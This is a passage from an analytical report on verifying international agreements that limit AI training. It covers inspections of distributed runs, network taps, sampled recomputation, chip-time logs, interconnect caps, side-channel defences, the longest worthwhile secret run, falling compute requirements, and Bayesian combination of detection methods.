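In the Covenant-72B run, each participant downloaded up to 19 updates per round, so the traffic at each machine indicated how many others were active. Such traffic records would also help inspectors check an owner's claim that a small node was not part of a larger run.

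Some evidence on a server disappears when the power goes off, since the server can hold the keys to its encrypted disks in memory that needs electricity. The inspection team would therefore need to keep the power on and include people who can copy the contents of a running machine. If the nodes share one copy of the model, each holds only part of it.

Inspecting one node also warns the operators of the rest, who will notice if it goes offline. The newest form of DiLoCo keeps training when a node drops out, so losing one of 34 nodes would cut the run's computing power by about 3%, and every other node would still have a recent copy of the model.

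Inspectors usually do better to watch a discovered node for a while, trace the others and visit them all on the same day. Over a 740-day run, a month of watching gives the evader about 4% more training, which is a modest loss early on but a serious one if the run is nearly finished.

Police already work this way against criminal networks. In February 2024, agencies from ten countries acted together against LockBit, a group that extorted money by locking victims' files, and took down 34 servers in eight countries. LockBit was back online with new servers within a week, which shows that seizing machines helps little while the people and the data remain.

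A yearly allowance of 18 visits would not cover a training run spread across 34 nodes. Negotiators could count a group of linked sites as one visit, or exempt follow-up visits prompted by a confirmed find.

### Forbidden work at a permitted site

Counting chips at declared sites is becoming more routine. Nvidia will require foreign cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips to install its tracking software, and it will send its own staff to check that exported chips are where they should be, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The software covers more than 100,000 chips so far, a small part of the millions in use. Nvidia has not said what will happen to customers who refuse.

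Such checks establish where a chip is. They don't show whether it is answering customers' questions, as the operator has declared, or training a forbidden model, because the two look the same from a few metres away.

Most of the work on this problem aims to monitor existing chips from outside instead of building trustworthy new ones. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya, assumes the hardest case, in which a government and all its companies cheat together. It also assumes that the evader wants to stay in the agreement and so must avoid getting caught. Monitoring can therefore miss some cheating attempts, as long as the risk of detection outweighs the gain.

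### Recording what goes in and out

A network tap is a device that copies the traffic on a cable without interrupting it. In Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, taps sit on every cable between a cluster and the outside world and turn the traffic into hashes. The fuller design in Cankaya's working paper runs as follows:

1. The tap calculates a hash for each batch of traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
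2. The operator keeps the original data on site.
3. At any later date, the verifier picks some hashes at random.
4. The operator loads the matching data into sealed computers inside the data centre.
5. Those computers check that the data produces the same hashes, rerun the work and report only whether it broke the rules.

The operator commits to hashes of its records before it knows which records the verifier will ask for. If it can't produce data that matches a hash, it fails the check. It also can't learn in advance how to fool the screening software, because the verifier can recheck old records with a program written years later.

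The operator needs to know that the tap isn't a spying device, so it gets a copy of everything the tap sends, calculates the same hashes itself and compares them. It also passes the tap's signal through its own equipment, which strips out any information hidden in the timing or the light.

Taps at the edge of a data centre would cost less than 0.01% as much as the site, according to Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*. Links inside the building carry far more data, so taps there would have to be phased in. For chips that only answer users, the monitored group can be as small as a few hundred, and edge taps would capture the questions and answers. Monitoring a declared training run needs either a much larger group or taps on the fast internal links.

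Ordinary network taps are a mature product, and the Frankfurt stock exchange uses 60 of them to record its traffic. Nobody has yet shown that a version for use between rival states can withstand attack, and Cankaya lists basic questions that remain open, such as how to install the taps securely and how to power them.

### Rerunning a sample of the work

A hashed record may have been false from the start, so the sealed computers repeat the declared computation. The result should match the record exactly.

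Exact matches are hard to get because chips round numbers, and the order in which they add them affects the last digits. Cankaya argues that the operator can solve this by recording five things: the type of chip, the model's parameters, how the work was divided between chips, the software versions and the number of requests processed together. Only the last changes from moment to moment. Cankaya has demonstrated exact reruns in software for one small model, Qwen3 4B, with a program that was not built for speed.

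Neither government would trust the other's computers to do the rerun, so the design uses at least three sets of computers, one trusted by each side and one by a third party. The sets release a verdict only if all their results agree. The fast chips that repeat the work never receive the operator's claimed answer, so a sabotaged chip can't copy it.

A verifier needs to check only a tiny share of an operator's computation. Cankaya illustrates this with zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving that a computation was correct without revealing the data. A proof for a 13-billion-parameter model took about 800 seconds on one chip. An operator that handles 17 billion requests a day with 200,000 chips could set aside 100 of them for proofs and prove about 11,000 requests daily, or one in 1.6 million. If no proof failed in a day, the verifier could be 95% confident that fewer than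 0.028% of the requests broke the rules. An operator that kept breaking the rules at that rate would have a 95% chance of being caught each day.

Cankaya expects automatic checks on millions of workloads a day, which makes false alarms a bigger worry. If hardware faults caused one in a million checks on honest workloads to fail, the verifier would have several suspicious results every day, and an evader could blame a real violation on a fault. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance on steps that lead to a clear finding of error or cheating, but leaves those steps to negotiators.

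### Accounting for chip time

Sampling can check only recorded work. A chip with no record might be switched off, or it might be training something forbidden. The verifier can look for missing records by comparing the total hours the chips should have worked with the hours in the operator's log.

Larsen and Dean describe how AI companies could log their computing use to support a cap on research computing. Each entry would give the chip hours, the type of chip, the user, and the model or code involved. Staff and AI tools would sort the entries by purpose and estimate how much time chips stood idle. The company would publish the totals about every two weeks, with descriptions of perhaps 30 projects picked at random from those it classed as harmless.

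Larsen and Dean concede that the basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but they think extra safeguards could keep the error at about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. Nobody has tested this figure. If it means 6% of all chip time, it would be tolerable for a cap on shares, but a limit on total FLOP needs much more precision. Six per cent of a 100,000-H100 site is 6,000 chips, which could reach 10^25 FLOP in 19 days and 10^26 in a little over six months.

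A chip in full use draws several times as much power as an idle one, so a meter on each rack can test a claim that the rack was idle. The verifier can also check whether a machine's memory holds a secret model by trying to fill it with random data, then requesting randomly chosen pieces and timing the replies. A machine still holding a model would not have room for all the random data and would have to fetch some of it from elsewhere, which takes longer.

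Cankaya estimates that such a check would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a whole group of machines, and hours for their disks. Experiments have begun, but nobody has shown that timing can distinguish one server's memory from its neighbour's.

### Limits on links between groups of chips

A verifier may not need to look at the data if it can make large training runs impractical. Groups of chips that answer users' questions hardly need to communicate with each other, unlike groups that train one model together.

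*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates the bandwidth needed between groups of chips for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. In training, each group would send and receive about 260 gigabytes a second. A group of 72 chips answering questions needs about 1.4 megabytes a second. A bandwidth cap between these two figures would allow normal service and block ordinary training.

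A project supervised by MIRI's Aaron Scher tested the idea on a cluster of two machines, each with two Nvidia A100 chips, connected by a 100-gigabit link. A monitoring program recorded the traffic on this link every 15 seconds while the machines ran different kinds of work.

| Work | Traffic between the two machines |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, 8-billion-parameter model | 2 to 3 gigabytes a second |
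| Training with DiLoCo, one exchange every 500 steps | None, then bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes a second |
| Generating images | Up to about 700 kilobytes a second |
| Answering in text | About 10 kilobytes a second |

The alarm was set at 1 megabyte a second. DiLoCo cut the total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but each exchange still set off the alarm. A hard cap at the same rate would make ordinary training far too slow to be practical.

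The test shows the method works against the simplest form of low-communication training. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test compressed updates, though, and Covenant-72B's updates were 146 times smaller than full ones. With the same compression, an update for their 8-billion-parameter model would be about 0.2 gigabytes, and a link capped at 1 megabyte a second could carry it in under four minutes. Sites that serve only text could have a tighter cap, because text needs about a hundredth of the proposed limit. At 10 kilobytes a second, the same update would take six hours.

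Sarbakysh and Moskvin are frank about other weaknesses:

- Their monitor is software on the operator's own machines, so the operator could easily falsify the readings.
- Some kinds of training need little communication. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model spends most of its time generating attempts at a task, which looks like ordinary service.
- Loading a model onto the chips at the start breaks the limit, so the rules need an exception for it.
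- The cap does nothing about training inside a single group.

The last weakness matters most for low thresholds. A modern rack holds 72 Blackwell chips, worth about 180 H100s. At full speed, it would pass the 10^24 FLOP threshold for a ban in the MIRI draft in about 64 days without sending anything across a capped link. The same rack would need more than 17 years to reach 10^26 FLOP, so the link cap would be much more useful at that threshold.

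### Information that bypasses the monitors

Taps and link caps cover the cables that the verifier knows about. An operator might try to get data out by another physical route, called a side channel. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) reviews the published research on these channels and proposes defences that operators could add to existing buildings.

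The review's goal is to limit leaks to a few kilobits a second. This is much cheaper than blocking every leak, and leaks that slow are nearly useless for training. At 5 kilobits a second, copying a 70-billion-parameter model would take over three years.

The defences are layered, so an evader who defeats one still risks detection by the others. Metal enclosures and filters weaken stray signals, and deliberate noise masks what is left. Sensors monitor for signals that should not be there, and inspectors make unannounced visits to look for hidden hardware, sometimes taking a machine apart.

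MIRI estimates that the parts would cost between $35,000 and $150,000 for a group of eight racks, or 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the racks. The estimate excludes guards. Dismantling ten racks beyond repair would also destroy about $40 million of equipment each time. The proposal comes from three weeks of desk research. Nobody has built it, and MIRI expects states would want to test a prototype by attacking it before relying on it.

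### How ready the tools are

Engineers have started to build several of these systems. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the firm's pilot, which combines taps and recomputation on one rack of Nvidia H200s. The startup Lucid Computing runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes the results, including failures. This account comes from the developers and gives no results yet.

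| Method | Furthest public use or test | Main gap in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Short-notice visits to declared sites | New START, until March 2020 | No agreement on AI provides for them |
| Challenge inspections | Rules in force since 1997, never used | Willingness to request them |
| Network taps | Commercial use, and a pilot on one rack | A version that rivals would trust |
| Recomputation | The same pilot, and exact reruns of a small model | Speed, and tests on frontier models |
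| Chip-time accounting | Companies' own logs | Outside auditors, and a tested error rate |
| Interconnect limits | Four chips in two machines | Monitors that the operator can't falsify |
| Side-channel defences | A review of published research | A prototype |

A treaty signed today could not rely on the last five of these. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026) concludes that a pause in training would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. The monitoring tools would then allow the data centres to switch back on. David is a self-described non-expert who relied heavily on AI agents for the research, but the conclusion fits what the developers report about their own progress.

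### Switching chips off under watch

Verifying that chips are off is much easier than verifying what they compute. Inspectors count the chips and the operator cuts the power. The inspectors then seal the switches and install cameras. The verifier can also check from outside that the site no longer gives off heat and that its electricity use has dropped sharply.

The building would still use some electricity for lighting, security and other needs, and the verifier would have to account for it. One megawatt of unexplained load at a large site could run about 1,000 H100s, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in 12 days. Seals on each rack are therefore safer than a single meter at the gate.

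Seals can help inspectors detect a violation but not prevent it, as North Korea's nuclear programme shows. In 1994, North Korea agreed to freeze its reactor and reprocessing plant at Yongbyon. The IAEA monitored the freeze for eight years with seals, cameras and resident inspectors. In December 2002, North Korea broke the seals, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors. The agency knew at once, but it had no power to stop the restart.

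Extracting plutonium took North Korea months, which gave other governments some time to respond. A data centre could restart much faster, and once running, a site with 100,000 H100s can do 10^25 FLOP in little more than a day. Seals on an intact data centre therefore give very little warning. Moving some essential parts, such as the network switches, to a guarded store in another country would extend the warning to the time the owner needed to replace them.

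A shutdown is also very expensive. At the MIRI draft's price, the world's stock of chips at the end of 2025 would have cost about $620 billion, and the chips would lose value every month they stood idle. Owners and their customers would press hard for exemptions. Governments could reduce this pressure by first letting small groups of chips go back to answering users, with the cables between groups removed. Inspectors can check by eye that the cables are gone, long before a secure network tap is ready.

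## How longer runs and falling compute needs change detection

A limit on training compute has to hold for years, and enforcing it gets harder over that time. An evader can make up for having only a small hidden cluster by running it for longer. Better algorithms also cut the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, so smaller clusters become worth hiding.

### The longest run worth finishing

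A developer who spends too long training one model loses to a rival who starts later with better chips and methods. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, turned this into a formula. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date. Waiting before starting leaves less time to train, but brings cheaper computing, better algorithms and a larger budget. Waiting stops paying off when the time left falls to

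T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I).

Here g_H, g_S and g_I are the growth rates of computing per dollar, algorithmic efficiency and spending, respectively. Each is the natural logarithm of a yearly multiple, so a threefold yearly increase gives a rate of ln 3, or about 1.10. Rahman uses the formula to set the maximum length of a secret run.

| | Today's pace | Under a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar | 1.37× a year (0.315) | 1.06× (0.058) |
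| Algorithmic efficiency | 3× (1.099) | 1.5× (0.405) |
| Spending | 3.5× (1.253) | 1.03× (0.030) |
| Sum of the logarithms | 2.67 | 0.493 |
| Longest worthwhile run | 4.5 months | 740 days |

The treaty rates come from Rahman's correspondence with the MIRI drafters. Their treaty aims to stop progress, but Rahman assumes it would only slow it. Algorithmic progress makes up more than four-fifths of the treaty total, so the 740-day limit depends mostly on how well the treaty restricts research. The limit would be about 10 months if algorithms still improved threefold a year, and over 11 years if they stopped improving.

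The formula assumes that the developer buys all its chips at the start. Epoch AI now leaves spending out, because developers can add new chips during a run, and puts today's limit at 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2. This raises the treaty figure only slightly, to about 26 months, so a treaty now roughly triples the worthwhile length of a run instead of multiplying it by more than five.

*Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”*, a 2023 test of the model, concludes that real developers don't plan this way but that the upper limits are still plausible. An evader who only wants to reach a certain ability, and isn't racing anyone, could also train for longer than the formula suggests.

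### Longer runs are smaller but more exposed

A 2-megawatt cluster of 2,000 H100s could reach 10^26 FLOP in 740 days. Finishing in 4.5 months would take about 11,000 H100s and 11 megawatts, a cluster large enough for satellites to find if nobody disguises it. By slowing progress, a treaty makes the smaller, less conspicuous cluster worthwhile.

A longer run leaves more time to get caught. Rahman notes that the chance of detection adds up over a run but gives no rate. The chance compounds over months as it does over front companies or insiders, so an illustrative 5% a month comes to 1 − 0.95^4.5 ≈ 21% over 4.5 months and 71% over two years. This calculation assumes that the chance is the same each month and independent of earlier months. A project that has gone unnoticed for a year is probably better hidden than average, so the true figure for a long run would be lower.

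The verifier also has to find the project before training ends. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that inspectors can't confirm that a developer has deleted every copy of a finished model. The largest open models take up only about a terabyte, and a model that needed 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few.

Even a modest risk of detection pushes an evader toward a shorter run, which needs more chips at once. A 5% monthly risk works like another growth rate of about 0.62 a year in the formula. If getting caught means losing everything, the evader's expected gain is highest for a run of about 11 months under the treaty's growth rates, less than half of the 740 days.

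When a run is spread over many small sites, finishing it faster can make detection more likely because it requires more sites. Rahman's 10^25 FLOP run uses 34 sites for 740 days. Finishing in six months would take roughly 250 sites, judging by how efficiency falls as sites are added in Rahman's other cases. The table compares the two runs under three illustrative detection risks.

| Source of the risk | 34 sites, 740 days | About 250 sites, six months |
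|---|---|---|
| 5% a month for the project as a whole | 71% | 26% |
| 0.1% a month for each site | 56% | 78% |
| 1% once for each site's front company | 29% | 92% |

The risk of a leak from the few people who know the whole plan depends mainly on time, which gives evaders a reason to keep the run short. But other risks grow with the number of sites, and a longer run can use fewer sites. Rahman expects that some evaders, including those training the most capable models, would choose long runs.

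Rahman also claims that a six-month limit would still leave the simulated runs far above the compute thresholds, but this can't be true of the cheapest runs. In six months, the two-site run that breaks MIRI's ban would do only a quarter of its training, about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which is well below the 10^24 limit.

### How fast the compute requirement falls

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less training compute a newer model needs to match an older one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the improvement at two- to sixfold a year, based on a 2024 study. Barnett gives a range of 3 to 60.

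In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho compares the main estimates, including his own work from 2024, 2025 estimates by Parker Whitfill and colleagues and by Aaron Scher, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Ho also co-wrote.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3× | 2 to 40 |
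| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6× | 2 to 50 |
| The same paper, direct comparison of models | 10× | 2 to 400 |
| Scher, 2025 | 20× | 2 to 200 |
| Ho's best guess, 2026 | 10× | 2 to 50 |

The ranges aren't strictly comparable because some are 95% intervals, some are 80% intervals and one is the spread of results. The highest central figure, about 60, comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which averages the trends at different levels of ability using subjective weights.

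The estimates vary so much because developers rarely publish their training compute, and tests of ability soon become too easy. A few models can then distort an estimate. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. If that rate continued for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million.

Some of the measured progress also comes from distillation, training a small model on the output of a larger one, called the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the original training compute. Such comparisons usually leave out the compute used to train the teacher. An evader could avoid using that compute if a suitable teacher were already available.

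### From 10,000 chips to 1,000

If the compute requirement falls by a factor r each year, a run that needs 10,000 chips will need only 1,000 after

ln 10 / ln r years.

The compute needed to reach a given level of performance would fall tenfold in 2.1 years if progress is threefold a year, or in one year if it is tenfold. The same fall would take 3.3 years at the slow end of Ho's range and seven months at the fast end.

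By then the site would be too small for satellites to find reliably, and the chips would cost about $31 million instead of $310 million, so many more companies and groups could afford to break the rules. If chips also keep getting about 1.6 times more energy-efficient each year, the power needed would fall from 10 megawatts to 1 in about 18 months if compute needs fall threefold a year, or 10 months if they fall tenfold.

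Compute needs can fall suddenly, which an average rate doesn't show. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. That equals nearly two years of progress at a threefold rate per year, and a verifier might get no warning of the next such drop.

A compute limit might itself slow algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more in larger training runs: switching from an older design to transformers, and training on more text relative to the size of the model. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* infers that the apparent gains would have been much smaller if training runs had not grown.

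The evidence for this is thin. The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the results to 10^23. Ho adds that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which he thinks is easier to explain by better data. I would not rely on a compute limit as a substitute for research restrictions.

### Lowering the threshold

The simplest response is to lower the limits as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues calculate that the minimum size of cluster a verifier monitors must fall by a factor of three each year to give the same assurance, and their draft treaty allows the parties to change its thresholds.

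To keep up with threefold annual progress, the cluster limit would have to fall from 16 H100-equivalents to one in two and a half years. At tenfold progress, it would have to do so in 14 months. After that, the verifier would have to monitor ordinary consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and consider morally undesirable in any case.

A fixed threshold weakens as quickly as the compute needed to train a given model falls. If that compute falls tenfold each year, in two years 10^24 FLOP would produce a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today.

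### Restricting research

The MIRI drafters would therefore restrict research on more capable general AI, not just training. Scher lists 28 ways to support such restrictions, though some prevent violations without verifying compliance.

Scher prefers automated checks for companies that have declared themselves. Software would screen their code and experiment logs and report only suspected breaches, which would protect trade secrets. Full-time auditors could work on site, as Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors have done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

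Inspectors could also look for unfamiliar methods in training on monitored chips. An evader might test ideas on a small hidden cluster and then use a large declared one for the main run, where inspectors could spot the new method. This check would not help if the main run were also secret.

Research leaves little physical trace, unlike a large training run. Scher says that chips and data centres are the only inputs to research with a notable footprint, and that it needs few of them. Barnett found in 2025 that about half the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than 8 H100-equivalents to develop. That is half the MIRI draft's cluster limit. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

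Small experiments may not be enough, though, because developers report that many ideas that work at a small scale fail at a larger one. To find out which ideas are worth using, researchers need bigger clusters, which are easier to detect. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, this applies especially to the most important advances.

A legal ban would also deter many people from frontier research. Scher informally estimates that effort on it would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but calls this figure speculative. This deterrent would not stop a state project. Barnett warns that a state could refuse to open its classified research to inspectors, leaving them unable to confirm that it had no secret programme.

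Automation could undo much of this. Interviews and whistleblowers work because research needs people. If AI systems could do the research alone, a secret project would need only chips. Scher calls hidden data centres the most difficult challenge, since an evader could use them both to test ideas and to run the AI systems doing the research. Scher also warns that governments could misuse the monitoring for political repression, and is unsure how well research restrictions can be verified.

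### Accepting a limited delay

Governments could instead limit training alone and accept that this would only delay AI progress for a while. Barnett thinks they would need some restrictions on research to delay it by more than a few months.

The length of the delay also depends on how many chips an evader has hidden. A model that needs 100,000 H100-equivalents for 4.5 months would take 45 months to train on 10,000 hidden chips with today's methods. Better algorithms would shorten the run, so the evader would finish soonest by waiting until the run would take 1/g_S years, then starting it. The table shows the time from the start of an agreement to a finished secret model.

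| Yearly fall in compute needed | 10,000 hidden chips | 1,000 hidden chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× (Rahman's treaty rate) | 3.5 years | 9.2 years |
| 3× | 2.2 years | 4.3 years |
| 10× | 1.4 years | 2.4 years |

These figures leave out faster chips, later purchases and the losses from spreading a run over several sites. Even so, the delays are longer than Barnett's few months, because a small cluster is slow. Scher and colleagues say a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. Only one case in the table gives a delay that long, and it requires both slower research and a hidden stock of no more than 1,000 chips.

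Research restrictions add little if the verifier has missed a large cluster. Slowing progress from threefold to 1.5-fold a year gains 1.3 years if 10,000 chips are hidden and almost five years if 1,000 are. A government would also struggle to tell which row of the table applied, since current estimates of progress span all three rows. Barnett sees no reliable warning before control is lost, and so recommends that governments start tracking chips now.

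## Combining evidence from several methods

No method can detect every kind of hidden training run, so a verifier has to use several together. The table rates eight methods against five evasions. A method "fails" if the evasion leaves almost no useful signal, "weakens" if it leaves some, "holds" if the evasion makes little difference, and "gains" if the evasion gives the verifier more to find. The ratings are judgements based on evidence about each method separately, because nobody has tested the methods together. The containers column assumes a fleet of about 100, and the distributed-run column assumes at least 34 sites, as in Rahman's 10^25 FLOP case.

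| Method | Concealed large site | Containers | Distributed run | Dead drops | Hidden work at a declared site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and infrared | Weakens | Fails | Fails | Holds | Fails |
| Electricity records | Weakens | Fails | Fails | Holds | Weakens |
| Chip registry | Holds | Holds | Gains | Holds | Fails |
| Payments and purchases | Holds | Holds | Gains | Weakens | Fails |
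| Insider reports | Gains | Holds | Gains | Gains | Holds |
| Short-notice inspections | Holds | Weakens | Weakens | Holds | Weakens |
| Intercepted messages and traffic | Holds | Holds | Holds | Fails | Holds |
| Monitoring inside data centres | Fails | Fails | Fails | Weakens | Holds |

A large concealed site leaves the verifier the most evidence. It still gives off heat, and its construction may show up in old satellite images. However, a state might hide the electricity generation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, and notes that the nuclear reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate that much. Hiding a site also takes extra people, which makes insider reports more useful. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives the example of an underwater data centre, which might require hiring one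 of the few companies that have built one.

Containers and distributed runs defeat the methods that search for buildings, but they don't hide the chips from a registry or the money from a bank. Baker and colleagues similarly expect satellite images and inspections to struggle against decentralised training, while whistleblower programmes and records of who has held each chip could still work. If an evader could train on thousands of consumer machines, they think only the methods that rely on people would still work. The gains from combining methods also disappear for small runs, such as Rahman's two-site run, which needs 32 chips and perhaps five people.

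Dead drops fully defeat only message interception, which reveals little about most training runs. They also weaken financial evidence, because investigators often need an email to connect a payment with a destination, as in the Lui smuggling case. A courier could also carry a disk past the taps on a data centre's cables, but every courier is another possible informant.

When an evader hides forbidden work at a declared site, the chips are where the registry lists them and the owner bought them legally, so registry and purchase records would not expose the work. Detection then depends on insiders and on monitoring equipment inside the building, most of which is still at the prototype stage. Inspectors could at least make sure that the building has no secret rooms, as the IAEA already does at nuclear plants by checking the design and visiting during construction.

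### What finding nothing proves

Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 5% chance that a rival has a hidden site. It searches with three methods, which would miss such a site 50%, 40% and 30% of the time and never raise a false alarm. None of them finds anything. All these numbers are illustrative. If m is the chance that all three methods miss a site that exists, then

chance of a hidden site after finding nothing = (0.05 × m) ÷ (0.05 × m + 0.95).

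If the methods fail independently, the chance that all three miss a hidden site is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06, and finding nothing lowers the probability that a site exists from 5% to about 0.3%. If the two weaker methods miss every site that the best one misses, the chance that all three miss is 0.3, and finding nothing lowers the probability only to about 1.6%, the same as with the best method alone.

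Methods usually fail together because one party controls them all. Suppose the three methods are bank reports, electricity records and staff interviews. A company that hides a site controls none of these completely, so a figure that assumes the methods are independent is roughly right. That figure doesn't hold for a state, which can block all three with a few orders.

An intermediate case shows how quickly this matters. Suppose that in one case in five the state controls all three sources and every method misses. In the other four cases the methods fail independently, and each method's overall miss rate is the same as before. They must then miss 37.5%, 25% and 12.5% of the time in those other cases, so

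m = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375 × 0.25 × 0.125 ≈ 0.21.

The combined miss rate is more than three times the independent figure, although no single method has become worse.

| Chance before the search | Independent failures | One in five shares a cause | All fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| 50% | 6% | 17% | 23% |

The second row matters for rivals, who are likely to suspect each other from the start. In the intermediate case, a government that initially sees a 50% chance of a hidden site would still put the chance at 17% after a search that finds nothing.

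Adding a method helps only if it fails for different reasons from the others. In the intermediate case, a fourth method that misses half of all sites, but doesn't depend on the suspected state, would cut the chance in the first row from 1.1% to 0.5%. A fourth method of the same quality that the state could also switch off would barely change it. Foreign satellites, the sales records of foreign chip makers and people who have left the country are therefore more useful than their individual miss rates suggest. The Federation of American Scientists similarly argues that satellite images give analysts an independent check on public lists of data centres, which vary in accuracy.

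Small sites can also make several methods fail together, even if no government helps to hide them. They are harder to detect with satellite images, electricity records, financial records and insider reports, so a verifier who searches for 100-kilowatt sites with all four methods and finds nothing has learned very little.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Each layer is a set of similar methods that could, if fully built, verify compliance without the other layers. They designed the layers for projects that use thousands of chips for months.

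| Layer | How it works | What it backs up | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips run only approved software and keep signed records of their work | Taps and sensors, which estimate the work from outside | Untrusted manufacturers, and older chips that may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared work | Chips whose own records may be false | The strongest version needs redesigned network hardware |
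| Analogue sensors | Power meters and similar devices help to check that declared work accounts for all the chips' time | Taps that see only part of the traffic | Errors large enough to hide a small run |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | The technical layers, since defeating them takes people | A few loyal accomplices |
| Interviews | Staff reveal violations by mistake or contradict each other | Whistleblower programmes, if nobody volunteers | People who lie well |
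| National intelligence | Agents, intercepted messages and hacking | Every layer that needs the suspected state's consent | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Methods that rely on people can reveal a violation directly, or an attempt to defeat the equipment. For example, a specialist in hardware manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people in a company would normally learn of a change to an existing chip's design, because the company's software requires several approvals.

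Each layer has to complete four tasks:

1. Confirm that declared computing happened as declared.
2. Confirm that it followed the rules.
3. Confirm that declared data centres did no other work.
4. Confirm that there are no undeclared clusters.

An evader will choose the violation that the verifier is least likely to detect, so an agreement is only about as strong as its weakest verification task. If the verifier would catch 95% of false declarations but only 40% of hidden clusters, an evader would build a hidden cluster, and the overall detection rate would be 40%. An evader could also split a violation between unrecorded work at declared sites and a small hidden cluster. To prevent this, the parties could set the threshold for each task at half the overall limit.

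The six layers offer the least protection on the fourth task. Locks that stop chips and servers from running without permission would make hidden clusters useless, but only if manufacturers build them in or inspectors fit them to servers they know about. Records of who has held each chip, like a registry, would miss chips sold before the records began. To find those chips, the verifier would rely mainly on the three layers that depend on people, two of which need access to the staff of an undeclared project.

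The six layers are also not fully independent, because five of them need the suspected state to admit equipment or let its people talk. A state could disable all five by withdrawing its cooperation. That would be conspicuous, and an agreement could treat the refusal itself as a violation, as nuclear safeguards do.

Baker and colleagues list another 15 methods as supplements, including satellite images, financial audits and inspections of suspected sites. They think each method either can be evaded or covers too little on its own. But evading one method can expose the evader to another. For instance, forging accounts is riskier when the accountant can collect a reward for reporting it.

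### From a missing chip to an inspection

Evidence from several methods is most useful when investigators start with the methods that are cheapest and least likely to alert the suspect. Suppose the chip registry shows that 2,000 H100s sold by one dealer never reached a declared site. Those chips could form a 2-megawatt cluster capable of reaching 10^26 FLOP in 740 days. Most such gaps would have innocent explanations, such as lost paperwork, chips in storage or scrapped equipment, but suppose that one in 20 is a hidden cluster.

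The dealer's invoices name a haulage company as the buyer. Investigators check whether it also bought servers, network switches and industrial cooling. A cluster needs all three, so these purchases would suggest that someone is building one, rather than that the dealer has mislaid some paperwork. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing an organisation's spending with its purpose, as with an AI company that claims to have used $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations.

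The investigators then ask the electricity company about the haulier's warehouses. One has drawn a steady 2 megawatts since the spring. Before that, it used almost nothing at night.

| Evidence | How often a hidden cluster would produce it | How often an innocent gap would | Chance of a hidden cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in the registry | | | 5% |
| Matching purchases | 80% | 10% | 30% |
| Steady load at a warehouse | 70% | 7% | 81% |

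Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by the ratio of its two percentages. The purchases are eight times as likely under one explanation as under the other, so they raise the odds from 1:19 to 8:19. The electricity record raises them to 80:19. The percentages are illustrative, but the example shows why no single clue needs to be conclusive.

If the electricity company had found nothing unusual, the chance would have dropped from 30% to about 12%, which is still higher than when the investigation began. The investigators could then look for deliveries of diesel or gas in case the site generates its own power.

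As with tips, multiplying the clues together is valid only if they come from different sources. The order of the checks also matters, because although asking the haulier for an explanation first would be polite and easy, the chips might be gone by the following week.

A probability of 81% justifies an inspection but not an accusation. Inspectors might find a secret training run or a legitimate business that never registered its chips. They might also find 2,000 chips still in boxes, beside a new cold store that explains the electricity use.

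### The cost of false alarms

That investigation started from one gap with one named buyer. A verifier searching a whole country without such a lead has to sort through thousands of ordinary sites.

Suppose there are 10 hidden sites and 30,000 ordinary ones, the upper estimate for data centres of at least 1 megawatt. The verifier has three independent methods, each of which flags 90% of hidden sites and 5% of ordinary ones. The verifier can choose how many methods must flag a site before inspectors visit it, and is allowed 18 visits a year, as under New START.

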